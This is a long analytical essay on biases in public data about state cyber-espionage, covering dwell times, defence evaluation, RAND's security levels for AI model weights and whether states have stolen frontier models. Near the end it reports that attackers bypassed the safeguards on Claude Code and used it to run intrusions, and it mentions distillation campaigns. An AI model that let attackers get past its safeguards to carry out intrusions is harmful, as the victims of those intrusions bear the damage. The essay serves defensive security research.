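Mandiant's medians avoid most of this bias because every investigation counts once, regardless of how notable it is. The 393-day average for BRICKSTORM deserves more caution because Mandiant chose to highlight that program in a discussion of unusually long intrusions. For a company planning for spies who want lasting access, 122 days is a better starting estimate than 14 or 393. It is more likely too low than too high, because lost logs lower it and an increase in state intrusions would too.

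### Correcting for cases still to surface

Statisticians can partly correct for slow discoveries. Many of their methods come from research on AIDS in the 1980s, when health authorities learned of many cases months after the diagnosis. The basic correction is

corrected count = reported count ÷ share of cases that surface within the time elapsed

Suppose 40% of incidents become public within a year. If researchers know of 200 incidents from a particular month a year ago, the corrected count is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500, and 300 have yet to become public.

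The share is hard to estimate because cases that are not yet public are missing from the data. This absence, called truncation, makes the known delays look too short. Sangari and Dallal first estimated the long delays, using incidents old enough for such delays to have shown up, then worked towards the shorter ones. Because they found that delays changed over time, they repeated the estimate for a series of overlapping two-year periods.

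Their results suggest that American organisations discovered between 8% and 18% of their incidents almost at once, while the rest took much longer to become public. The uncorrected data showed the number of incidents falling in recent years, but after the correction it had been rising since 2016.

Sangari and Dallal tested the method by predicting how many incidents would be known a year later. Predictions from data up to 2017 were accurate for older months but too low for more recent ones, while predictions from data up to 2018 were mostly too high. The upward trend is therefore more believable than the exact counts.

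Eling and colleagues dealt with two delays in a commercial database owned by the data company Advisen. One was the time Advisen took to enter an incident after the first notice of it, which had a median of 538 days and an average of 836. When the researchers looked at what the database would have contained in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021, malicious incidents seemed each time to have declined recently, because many recent ones had not yet been entered.

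To correct for this, they estimated how many incidents had come to notice but were not yet in the database, added these to the known ones, and then estimated how many more had happened without anyone giving notice. The model estimates the number of incidents and the delays together, because a low count for a recent month can mean either few incidents or slow reporting. The corrected estimates show malicious incidents growing roughly exponentially for two decades. The study did not examine whether state intrusions grew the same way. If they did, published dwell times for state intruders would be too short, for the reason given in the growth example.

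Researchers could apply similar methods to dwell times, as Oppenheimer did to the delay between attack and press report. They would need the start and discovery dates of individual espionage cases, but Mandiant publishes medians and broad ranges.

Neither survival analysis nor a reporting-delay model can account for intrusions that never become public, so the 40% in the example above is a share only of those that eventually do. Very long delays are also a problem. For their first estimate, Sangari and Dallal treat the longest delay in the data as the longest possible. They then fit a curve that allows longer delays, but they assume its shape, and the fitting procedure penalises delays of more than ten years.

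Eling and colleagues checked whether companies were hiding certain kinds of incident by comparing incidents in the six months before and after American states introduced breach notification laws. If companies had been disclosing selectively, the laws should have changed the typical size of the losses or of the victims. Most of the tests showed no significant change, and the researchers concluded that selection bias was not a serious concern in their data. However, the tests covered only incidents involving personal data, and they included states with as few as ten incidents in each period, so they could easily have missed a moderate change. Companies also can't report intruders they have never noticed, even when the law requires notification.

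## Can known cases show which defences work?

Published cases can show how a defence failed at a particular company, but not how often it fails, because they leave out companies that withstood a state attack and companies that were breached without noticing.

Companies that stop an intrusion seldom have anything to announce. A login attempt fails or an employee deletes a message, and nobody learns that a state was behind it. EuRepoC's rules exclude most foiled attacks anyway. Other companies are breached without the public finding out. A researcher who compares breached companies with unbreached ones will count these as unbreached and wrongly conclude that their defences worked.

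### Breaches without a denominator

Imagine a list of 40 breached companies, 30 of which used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key, as well as a password. Since three quarters of the victims had MFA, it may seem to do little good. But a reader can't judge it without knowing its failure rate:

failure rate of a defence = breached companies that use it ÷ attacked companies that use it

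The list gives only the first of these numbers. If hackers attacked 1,000 companies in all, the 40 breaches could still reflect very different failure rates.

| Attacked companies that used MFA | Breach rate with MFA | Breach rate without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3.3% | 10% |
| 750 | 4% | 4% |
| 500 | 6% | 2% |

MFA is associated with a much lower risk in the first row, no difference in the second, and triple the risk in the third. For state intrusions, nobody knows how many companies were attacked. *Counting the costs* (2025), a report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, finds the same gap in cybersecurity generally, where policymakers lack the data to say how secure computer systems are or which measures improve security most.

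### The detection paradox

Some defences also help companies discover intrusions, which can make those defences look harmful. In an invented example, 100 companies monitor their networks well and 100 monitor them badly.

| | Well monitored | Poorly monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 10 | 30 |
| Share discovered | 80% | 20% |
| Intrusions discovered | 8 | 6 |
| Intrusions nobody notices | 2 | 24 |

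The better-defended companies suffered only a third as many intrusions as the others, but they report 8 and the others report 6. As with counts of tactics, the reported ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the shares discovered, here 1/3 × 4, or 4/3. If a defence comes with a fourfold increase in the share of intrusions discovered, it has to prevent more than three quarters of intrusions before the companies that use it report fewer than the others.

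In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2021* (2021), 64% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 39% of all businesses. Large companies are more attractive targets, but they also tend to have more people looking for intruders, which could explain part of the gap. Turner (2024), in *What do we know about cyber security in small firms*, repeats a warning from a later edition of the survey that small organisations may report less cybercrime because their monitoring is less sophisticated.

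Better detection can also hide a defence's benefit. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, found that no single protective technology, such as anti-malware software or access controls, significantly predicted whether a business had an incident. These technologies may make little difference, but if a product halves the number of intrusions and doubles the share that the company discovers, the company will still report as many as before.

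### Studies that compare companies

In *SoK* (2021), Woods and Böhme give the most careful review of this research. They asked which security measures reduce harm and concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence", according to a later review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024).

One difficulty is that companies differ in more than their defences. Woods and Böhme's model explains the harm a company suffers by three things: threat (how hard attackers try), exposure (how many ways in there are and how much there is to take) and security. A bank spends more on security than a bakery and is attacked more often, so in a simple comparison, spending appears to attract hackers. The review found published results in which companies that spent more or installed more updates appeared to suffer more breaches. When researchers allowed for threat and exposure, security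 helped to explain which companies suffered breaches, especially if they measured it in several ways.

*Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Böhme, 2021), a seminar summary of the same work, adds that omitted variables and sampling biases cast doubt on many of the results. It also reports that exposure explains more of the variation between organisations than preventive security does. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security measurements explained only another 3%. Security could still matter a lot, because hosting companies vary so much in size that size would dominate the comparison even if good security halved the abuse at every one of them.

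Von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg (2022), in *More Security, less Harm?*, also noted that very few studies had linked security measures directly to harm or allowed for differences between companies. Their data came from a survey of 5,000 German companies. Of these, 2,004 described an incident from the previous year, and 493 gave enough information for the main analysis. Since all 493 had suffered an incident, the analysis could help explain what incidents cost but not which measures prevent them.

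Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, show how much the choice of method matters. They analysed 993 Israeli companies from a compulsory government survey, all aware of security guidance the government had issued in 2017. In a simple regression, companies that had taken six basic precautions, including MFA and regular updates, were 9.5 percentage points more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year than comparable companies that had not. But the survey didn't record when companies took these precautions, and many had probably acted only after an attack.

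To get round this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many precautions companies take but has no other connection with attacks. They chose whether a company said it had fully implemented the 2017 guidance, because such a company had probably taken its precautions before the year in question. After adjustment for size, industry and similar factors, these companies were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have taken all six precautions. The results also imply that they were about 5.8 points less likely to have dealt with an attack. If the precautions account for that whole difference:

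effect of the six precautions = −5.8 ÷ 0.154 = about −38 percentage points

This would reduce the chance of an attack on the most exposed companies from 80% to 42%, so precautions now looked very effective in the same data that had made them look harmful.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 22 points and a 95% range from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. It also assumes that the guidance helped only through the six precautions. If companies that follow the 140 pages of official guidance also answer alerts faster, the estimate may overstate the precautions' effect. Gandal and colleagues think it is more likely to understate the effect, because some companies may have adopted the guidance after an attack.

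The survey counted any attack that a company had to handle, including unsuccessful attempts. Only about a tenth of the companies that had handled an attack reported any harm. An intrusion that nobody noticed counted as no attack, so the detection paradox could still affect the result.

### Cloudflare's account of a contained intrusion

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that speeds up and protects websites, has published an unusually detailed account of a successful defence. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes a November 2023 intrusion that the company attributed to an unnamed state.

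The intruders used credentials stolen in October from Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Cloudflare had meant to replace all of the several thousand exposed credentials, but missed four because it wrongly believed they were unused. On 15 November the intruders used some of those four to reach the company's internal wiki and bug database. The next day they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's. On 22 November they installed a program that gave them continuing access to the server, and over the following day they viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories. They copied 76 of these to the server, and Cloudflare assumed that the intruders had taken them.

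At 15:58 on 23 November the intruders added one of the stolen accounts to a group of administrators. This triggered an automatic alert two minutes later, and staff disabled the account at 16:35. The last sign of the intruders came the next morning.

The account is good evidence that some defences worked. The intruders tried many other systems, including the build system and a server with access to a data centre in Brazil. Cloudflare's logs show that these attempts failed, and the company credits its access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys with stopping them. The security vendor CrowdStrike investigated independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

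The Cloudflare case is weaker evidence about detection. The intruders had been in the wiki and bug database for eight days before the alert. In that time they created an account, installed their program and copied code without prompting any response that Cloudflare describes. If they had left before the afternoon of 23 November, the company might never have noticed them. Cloudflare believes they wanted lasting access to its global network, and if so, it stopped them. It also says that its source code is less valuable than that of companies that sell software. For a company whose main secret was its code, the same intrusion would have been a serious loss.

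One success isn't enough to calculate a success rate either. A fair test would include every company whose credentials the intruders took from Okta, including any that replaced them all and any that noticed nothing. If Cloudflare had replaced the last four credentials, the attack would probably have failed at the first login, and Cloudflare would have had no intrusion to report.

Companies also have more reason to write about intrusions they contained. Cloudflare sells the kind of security tools that it credits with limiting the damage, so its account is also an advertisement. A company whose barriers failed would have to explain the failure to customers and perhaps to a court. In an invented example, 100 companies use the same barriers, which hold at 50 of them. If 20% of those 50 companies publish a detailed account but only 4% of the others do, readers will see 10 successes and 2 failures,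 and the barriers will seem to work 83% of the time instead of 50%.

News coverage can over-represent failed defences, since failures as large as SolarWinds are hard to hide. But it rarely includes the hour-by-hour detail an outsider needs to judge which barrier stopped an intruder.

### Simulated attacks

Researchers can test defences without waiting for a real spy to be caught. In a red-team exercise, specialists attack an organisation with permission and record what its defenders notice. The organisers know about every intrusion, including the ones the defenders miss.

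CISA runs such exercises in the United States. In early 2023 it began one at a large federal agency without warning the agency's security staff. The team broke into one part of the network through an unpatched web server and into another by phishing. It took control of the agency's Windows network and then reached other organisations. The defenders had still not detected the team after five months, when CISA told them about the exercise. They then worked with CISA for about three months to improve detection.

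The team went unnoticed for five months and then revealed itself, so it might have gone unnoticed for longer. Five months already exceeds the 122-day median for espionage in Mandiant's investigations, which include only intrusions that somebody discovered. One agency's result can't show that the median is wrong, but it does show that an intruder can go unnoticed for that long in a large organisation that has security software and staff to run it.

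It also shows why a list of a company's defences is a poor guide to how well they work. A survey would have recorded the agency as having both detection software and a system that blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials. The software detected several of the team's tools, including the program delivered by the first phishing e-mail, but staff did not always review the alerts. The team got around the other system by using accounts that the agency had never enrolled, two of which had passwords more than eight years old.

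In another exercise at a critical infrastructure company, the defenders did better, though with some help. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, one employee opened the team's phishing files, but a technical control blocked them. The team then got in through a remote-control program that someone had left on a web server during earlier security testing. Within about two weeks, the team controlled a central Windows server.

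CISA considered the opening on the web server dangerous enough to report to the company at once. The defenders then searched, found much of the team's activity on Linux machines and eventually reduced its access to four machines. The team and its contacts at the company then agreed that the defenders should stop removing it so that the exercise could continue. Nobody can tell whether the defenders would have found the team without the warning, or removed it completely if they had not stopped.

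Such rules of engagement affect every exercise. At the federal agency, the team left the system logs intact, though a real spy might not have. At the company, insiders who knew of the exercise told the team which parts of the network to target, which a real spy would have had to work out. The team at the agency also began with known methods of attack. An exercise based on published methods can show which of those methods defenders miss, but not how they would cope with one that has never become public.

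The organisations tested aren't typical either. CISA can test federal agencies without their permission, but it assesses critical infrastructure companies only at their request (CISA, 2023). Companies that volunteer may take security unusually seriously, or may already suspect that theirs is weak. CISA publishes only some of its exercises, and one in which the defenders caught the team on the first day would offer fewer lessons. It does comment on its exercises more generally, saying that its teams commonly gain access to the system that controls Windows accounts, and that few defenders can quickly secure and monitor that system.

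Financial regulators rely less on volunteers. The Bank of England has run simulated attacks on important British financial firms for more than a decade. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms chosen by their supervisors to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. This removes much of the bias from relying on volunteers, but the firms are large and closely regulated, and the testers base their scenarios on threat intelligence, which has the gaps described earlier. Regulators also keep individual results confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often each defence failed.

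### Insurance claims and login records

Insurers know how many of their customers use a product, which lists of breaches don't show, so they can calculate the share of those customers who make a claim. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, which reviewed 18 studies of defences at real organisations, the insurer At-Bay received claims from 0.19% of customers running Microsoft's Exchange software, 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud e-mail and 0.07% of those using Google's.

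The insurance broker Marsh linked security questionnaires to later claims. A higher ratio in this table means that companies with the defence were less likely to make a claim.

| Defence | Marsh's ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as removing unneeded features | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers and servers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
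| E-mail filtering | 1.56 |
| MFA | 1.44 |

These ratios don't prove that the defences caused the difference. Marsh tested each defence separately, and a company that hardened its systems may also have done many other things well, as another study in the review suggests. After ransomware attacks, 69% of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so it was probably a sign of a better-run organisation.

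MFA came last in Marsh's list, but Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%. One explanation in the review is that companies apply it inconsistently. Even a company that uses hardware keys can have gaps. The stolen credentials used in the Cloudflare intrusion belonged to automated services, which can't press a key.

Account providers can also count attacks that fail, which few other sources can do. A study of Google accounts found that confirming a login on a device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing but 76% of targeted ones, so targeted attacks got through four times as often. Targeted attackers may not work for a state, but the gap suggests that a defence's record against ordinary criminals can overstate how well it works against spies. Microsoft and Google were studying their own products and might not have published a poor result.

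Insurance data have a similar weakness. A claim requires a tangible loss, which ransomware and fraud cause immediately. A spy who copies a design may cause no measurable loss, and a victim who never discovers the theft can't claim for it. If spies were behind one claim in a hundred, a defence that stopped every criminal but no spies would reduce claims by 99%.

Insurers also tend to study what they can see by scanning a company from the internet, which reveals outdated software more easily than the internal barriers that mattered at Cloudflare. Their customers may be unusual too, since insurers can refuse companies with poor security and some very large companies choose to cover their own losses.

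A ranking of defences based on insurance claims could mislead a company that worries mainly about spies, as the figures on e-mail show. At-Bay's data favour cloud e-mail, and another insurer, Coalition, also found more claims among companies that ran their own Exchange servers. But in 2023 the state intruders who had obtained Microsoft's signing key used it to read mail in Microsoft's cloud. They disrupted nothing, so their victims would have had little to claim for.

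## What do security plans for AI developers take from the record?

Security plans for AI developers use public cases mainly to show what attackers can do. They rely on experts to estimate the chance that each kind of attack would succeed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out a widely used framework of five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. A company at level 3 can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it needs level 4 or 5 against states.

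### How RAND turned cases into security levels

RAND first divided attacks into five categories by the resources behind them.

| Category | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang, or an insider with fewer resources but better access | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
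| 4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

It then listed 38 attack vectors. RAND uses this term for any step that brings an attacker closer to the weights, so the list includes exploiting a software flaw, bribing an employee and even a military takeover. A vector qualified on any one of three grounds:

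- RAND found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in a real attack.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.
- Several experts testified that attackers had used it, although the evidence was not public.

Security plans for AI developers use public cases to show what attackers can do, and even a very incomplete record can show that. For example, RAND cites the infection of Kaspersky employees' iPhones to show that attackers can get into a company that takes security very seriously. RAND also lists Operation Aurora among attacks that exploited software flaws, but describes it as a targeted phishing campaign. Both labels may be right, since an intruder can send an employee a link to a page that exploits a flaw in the browser. The choice of label would affect a count of how often each tactic was used, but RAND's list includes both tactics either way.

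The experts then scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each category of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation using that vector would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The final scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than mathematical averages.

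RAND also used public cases to overrule experts, disregarding any claim that a category of attacker couldn't use a vector if known cases proved otherwise. This method can correct only underestimates of attackers, because no known case can refute the claim that an attack is easy. That is probably the safer direction for correction, since advanced attacks are the ones most often missing from the record, but only the experts themselves can correct an exaggeration.

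The scores help determine which defences a company needs. RAND generally put a defence in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for the first three categories of attacker and higher for states, so companies need defences against them only from level 4. If criminals could actually use one of the eight, a company at level 3 would lack a defence it needs.

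RAND warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis of detected operations alone "would systematically underestimate the feasibility and frequency of advanced attack vectors".

The experts' statement is the most direct testimony available on how often such attacks become public, but it is imprecise. If "vast majority" means at least nine in ten, at most 10% of the attacks these experts knew of became public, and the share of all such attacks is probably lower, because the experts won't have known of every one. But officials mostly learn of attacks on governments, and perhaps of their own government's operations, which nobody has reason to announce, so attacks on companies may become public more often.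 Several experts may also have been thinking of the same operations.

### What experts add to the record

Experts can draw on classified cases that no public dataset includes. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, six were government national security staff who specialised in information security. Another 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who may know of intrusions their employers never announced.

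The drawback of relying on anonymous officials is that outsiders can't check what they say. Their recollections of an operation don't come with malware that a rival company could examine, as a vendor's report does.

The experts also disagreed much more about the two strongest categories of attacker, the fourth and fifth, than about the first three. Some thought security level 3 would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, discussed the reason in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo said defenders see tens of thousands of weaker attacks every year, but there is "huge uncertainty" about the strongest.

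The experts therefore agree only where public evidence is plentiful. Much of their agreement may come from that evidence, in which case their private knowledge resolves fewer questions than a planner would hope.

Nevo rejects the extreme views that good ordinary security keeps states out and that states can steal any information they want. Enough states have broken into companies with good ordinary security to refute the first view. Against the second, Nevo points out that states have wanted certain information and failed to get it. The argument against the first view is stronger because it needs only known intrusions. The argument against the second requires somebody to know that a state failed, and outsiders can't tell a failure from a secret success.

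RAND has since applied its method to a different target, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, some of which an employee could give away in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors and describes 38 as inherited from the earlier work and six as new. The new ones include reading a screen over somebody's shoulder and coaxing secrets out of employees.

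The test for including a vector also changed. A vector must now help an attacker learn the secret, be feasible, need its own defences, differ from the 2024 version or need changes to it, and be one that professionals can tell apart from other vectors. A documented attack can help establish feasibility but isn't essential.

The 2026 list omits "direct access to zero-days at scale", meaning a large stock of unknown flaws such as a powerful state might hold. The experts disagreed most about this vector and one other in 2024. It may have been left out because each vector on the list must need its own defences, and the list still includes individual zero-days. But a reader who used only the newer list might overlook a capability that nobody had ruled out.

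Twenty experts took part, ten in person at a workshop in May 2025 and ten remotely, all on condition that nobody would attribute remarks to them. According to the report, they judged each vector either feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. The score therefore partly measures how much the experts agree. If all 20 think an attack would work one time in three, it could get the highest score or the lowest, depending on whether they all call that feasible or infeasible.

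Opinions also depended on the experts' backgrounds. Some who had worked in traditional cybersecurity doubted that companies needed advanced physical protection, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against leaked radio signals. Most of those from the intelligence community thought it was essential for defending against states.

Each group may be generalising from the cases it has seen. People who defend networks mostly see intruders who leave traces on networks, while intelligence officers know about microphones and antennas that no network log would record. The officers may also overrate methods they have practised. A workshop with a different mix of participants could have produced different scores, so expert scores are also subject to selection bias.

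### The figures that planners use

AI developers seem to plan mainly by type of attacker rather than by how often attackers use each tactic. In 2024 RAND observed that companies' voluntary safety policies often set security goals by naming the attackers a model should be safe from, but did not yet include concrete plans for meeting those goals. Anthropic has since published its first risk report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, and the report includes an appendix on weight security that lists notable controls. RAND notes that developers have information they can't responsibly share, so their internal plans may use figures from past cases.

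Planning by type of attacker avoids most of the errors in published counts of tactics. A company that wants to block every method of attack available to a criminal gang doesn't need to know whether gangs use phishing in 6% or 20% of intrusions. It needs that information if it can't afford every defence and has to choose which to build first.

The figures in RAND's 2024 report mostly measure how much effort states put into hacking. RAND cites the 231 American operations from the leaked budget, an FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and a Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. These figures show that states can afford large campaigns, but not how often an AI developer will face one.

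RAND states that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, but it cites a 2017 RAND study of zero-days. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that study found an average of 6.9 years between an exploit developer first detecting a flaw and somebody else publicly disclosing it. A flaw can stay secret for that long even if each intrusion that uses it lasts only a week. RAND's claim may still be true, because Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage counts only discovered intrusions, but planners shouldn't treat the claim as a measured dwell time.

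Other important numbers don't come from cases. Nevo argues that if 50 employees can read a model's weights, and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that none of them does is about 37%. The calculation shows why a company should limit access, but the 98% is an assumption, and at 99.8% the chance would be about 90%.

Planners also use the levels to measure a company's security. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarised a Financial Times story of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company had reported that its security for its more capable models was not good enough. It called state attackers with new chains of zero-days "out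 of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer could stop them.

This kind of rating compares a company's defences with what experts think each level requires. It doesn't measure how often attackers have got past those defences. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, criticised the companies in the same story, but RAND had thanked her among its experts in 2024, so her criticism is not fully independent support for RAND's framework.

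### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no state theft of a frontier model's weights was publicly known. The best-known leaks had other causes. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's Llama model online, but according to Nevo, the company had been giving it to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's clients posted the French company's Miqu model. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 did not reach the systems where the company kept its models.

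In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, can reproduce some of the original's abilities, but it doesn't copy the weights.

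Developers are well placed to notice distillation because every question used for it passes through their systems. A spy who copies model weights may leave much less evidence. The public record could therefore contain many accusations of distillation and no reports of stolen weights, even if both had happened.

The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that no model weights were stolen. A company that already had an American model's weights would have less need to query it millions of times. But a spy agency might keep stolen weights for its own use, and a company with an old model's weights would still want answers from a newer model.

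### What silence is worth

The absence of any known theft should make a planner think a theft less likely, but how much less depends on whether a theft would have come to light. Written as odds, the calculation is

odds of a theft after silence = odds before considering silence × chance that a theft would have stayed secret

Suppose a planner initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that a state has stolen a particular developer's weights, and no theft has been made public. If a theft would have had a 15% chance of becoming public by now, and so an 85% chance of staying secret, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, a probability of 17.5%. If a theft would have had an 80% chance of becoming public, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, a probability of 4.8%.

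| Initial probability of a theft | If 15% of thefts would be public | If 50% would be public | If 80% would be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 45.9% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The first column is probably the most accurate for state attackers. The developer would first have to notice the theft, and US reporting laws would not normally require it to tell the public. RAND's experts said most comparable attacks stay secret. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. That figure covers ordinary crime and reports to the police, so it is only a rough guide for espionage.

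There are also reasons to expect more disclosure. Journalists watch the leading AI companies closely, and former employees talk. If a Chinese company offered a model that behaved almost exactly like an American one, researchers might suspect theft, although distillation could also produce the resemblance.

The absence of public reports is weaker evidence against recent thefts than against older ones. Suppose half of all thefts eventually become public, and that those have a median delay of three years and a constant chance of surfacing each year until they do. A theft from five years ago would have a 34% chance of being public, but one from last year only 10%. The newest models are usually the most worth stealing, and any theft of them has had the least time to become public.

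The lack of publicly known cases is stronger evidence against routine theft of model weights by states than against rare theft. If states had stolen weights ten times, and each theft had an independent 15% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would have stayed secret is only about 20%.

A developer can learn more from the absence of a known theft than outsiders can. If its monitoring would catch 80% of thefts and has found none, it should lower its estimate of the chance that a theft occurred by as much as the last column of the table shows. Better monitoring is therefore useful even when it finds no intruder, because it gives the company better grounds for believing that there was none.

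### What AI companies see in their own logs

AI companies are also a new source of information about attackers. When hackers use a commercial model, its provider can see what they ask it to do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese attackers had bypassed the safeguards on its programming tool, Claude Code, and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) describes this as the first known large-scale cyber campaign to run with minimal human involvement.

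Such logs could fill two gaps in the record. The provider doesn't depend on the victim to notice an intrusion, so its list of cases could serve as a second list in capture–recapture estimates, much as leaked files can. It may also see attacks that fail. If a provider published how many of, say, 30 targets an attacker broke into, and which defences stopped the attacker at the others, researchers would have the total number of targets, which lists of breached companies lack.

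But a provider sees only its own customers. Egan and Nie point out that attackers can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no company is watching. When Egan and Nie wrote, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best commercial ones. An attacker can also divide the work among several providers, so that none of them sees the whole attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that states run 100 campaigns with AI, 50 on commercial services and 50 on their own computers. Providers notice 40% of the commercial ones and publish half of those. The public record would contain 10 campaigns, all on commercial services. If half of the commercial campaigns moved to the states' own computers, the number published would fall to 5, even though states were still running 100.

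*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that many attackers will move away from commercial services if open models become good enough or safeguards become too restrictive. A provider that blocks misuse well might then lose sight of the attackers it most wants to study. The essay rates provider logs as the clearest of six sources on AI-run attacks. Three of the others, tests of models' hacking abilities, defenders' searches for flaws, and publicly available hacking tools, show what attackers could do. Criminals' online forums and investigations after an attack give some evidence of what attackers actually do, but skilled attackers seldom discuss their methods on forums.

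Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers some of the cases the company encountered between December 2025 and August 2026. They include operations with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). In the report, Anthropic also accuses two competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. The accusations may well be true, but Anthropic, like a security vendor, has a commercial interest in which cases it publishes.

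Anthropic gives the attackers its own labels, which begin with "GTG". Researchers who want to compare its cases with vendors' reports must match another set of names.

### When AI runs the attack

Past intrusions may be a poor guide to future ones because they relied on human operators, whose cost limits how many targets an attacker can pursue. Nevo says the SolarWinds intruders installed further malicious software at only about 200 (1%) of the 18,000 organisations with the tainted update, and controlled each attack by hand. An attacker with enough capable AI agents might pursue many more of the organisations it could enter.

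This also affects RAND's categories, which are defined by staff, time and money. If software can do the work of 100 specialists, a criminal gang with a category 3 budget might carry out an attack that used to require a state. RAND cautioned that its scores described feasibility in 2024 and that some might change substantially.

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers with ties to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the tool can automate attacks and let hackers target several organisations. The account is still too new and too general to show how the intruders got in or how much of the attack the tool carried out.

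*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI makes Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The effect on detection could go either way. Suppose each victim has a 1% chance of discovering a campaign. If AI lets the attacker go from 10 victims to 100, the chance that at least one discovers it rises from about 10% to 63%. But if AI also cuts each victim's chance of discovering it to 0.1%, the overall chance falls back to about 10%, and the campaign is no more likely to become public despite having ten times as many victims.

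AI-run attacks are also hard to recognise. Investigators may suspect AI when an intruder works faster than a person could, but an intruder can deliberately slow down. Egan and Nie write that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities. They recall that when Australia's online census failed in 2016, people suspected a foreign state, and it took months to establish that an amateur attack and poor preparation were to blame. Early counts of AI-run attacks could likewise include some that were not AI-run and miss others that were.

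### Proposals for better data

Egan and Nie want the United States to create an AI Security Review Board with full-time expert staff and the power to demand evidence. They model it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the 2023 theft of e-mail from Microsoft's cloud. That board had part-time members, few resources and no power to compel companies to cooperate, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025.

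Such a board would give researchers better descriptions of the cases it investigated. It would do less to improve the count of cases, because it would take on only incidents already discovered, and probably the most important of those. A company that expects a public report on its mistakes also has less reason to look closely at a strange login. Egan and Nie acknowledge that companies fear liability, and call for lasting legal protection for those that share information about threats. When they wrote in February 2026, Congress had extended the existing protection only until September.

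*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange", where AI providers, cloud companies and others would combine what they know about AI-run attacks. If the members used common identifiers, they could tell when several of them had recorded the same attack, which would make estimates of the total number of attacks more reliable. The exchange would still depend on what its members were willing to share. It would also miss attackers who ran their own models on their own computers, unless a victim or a cloud company noticed them.

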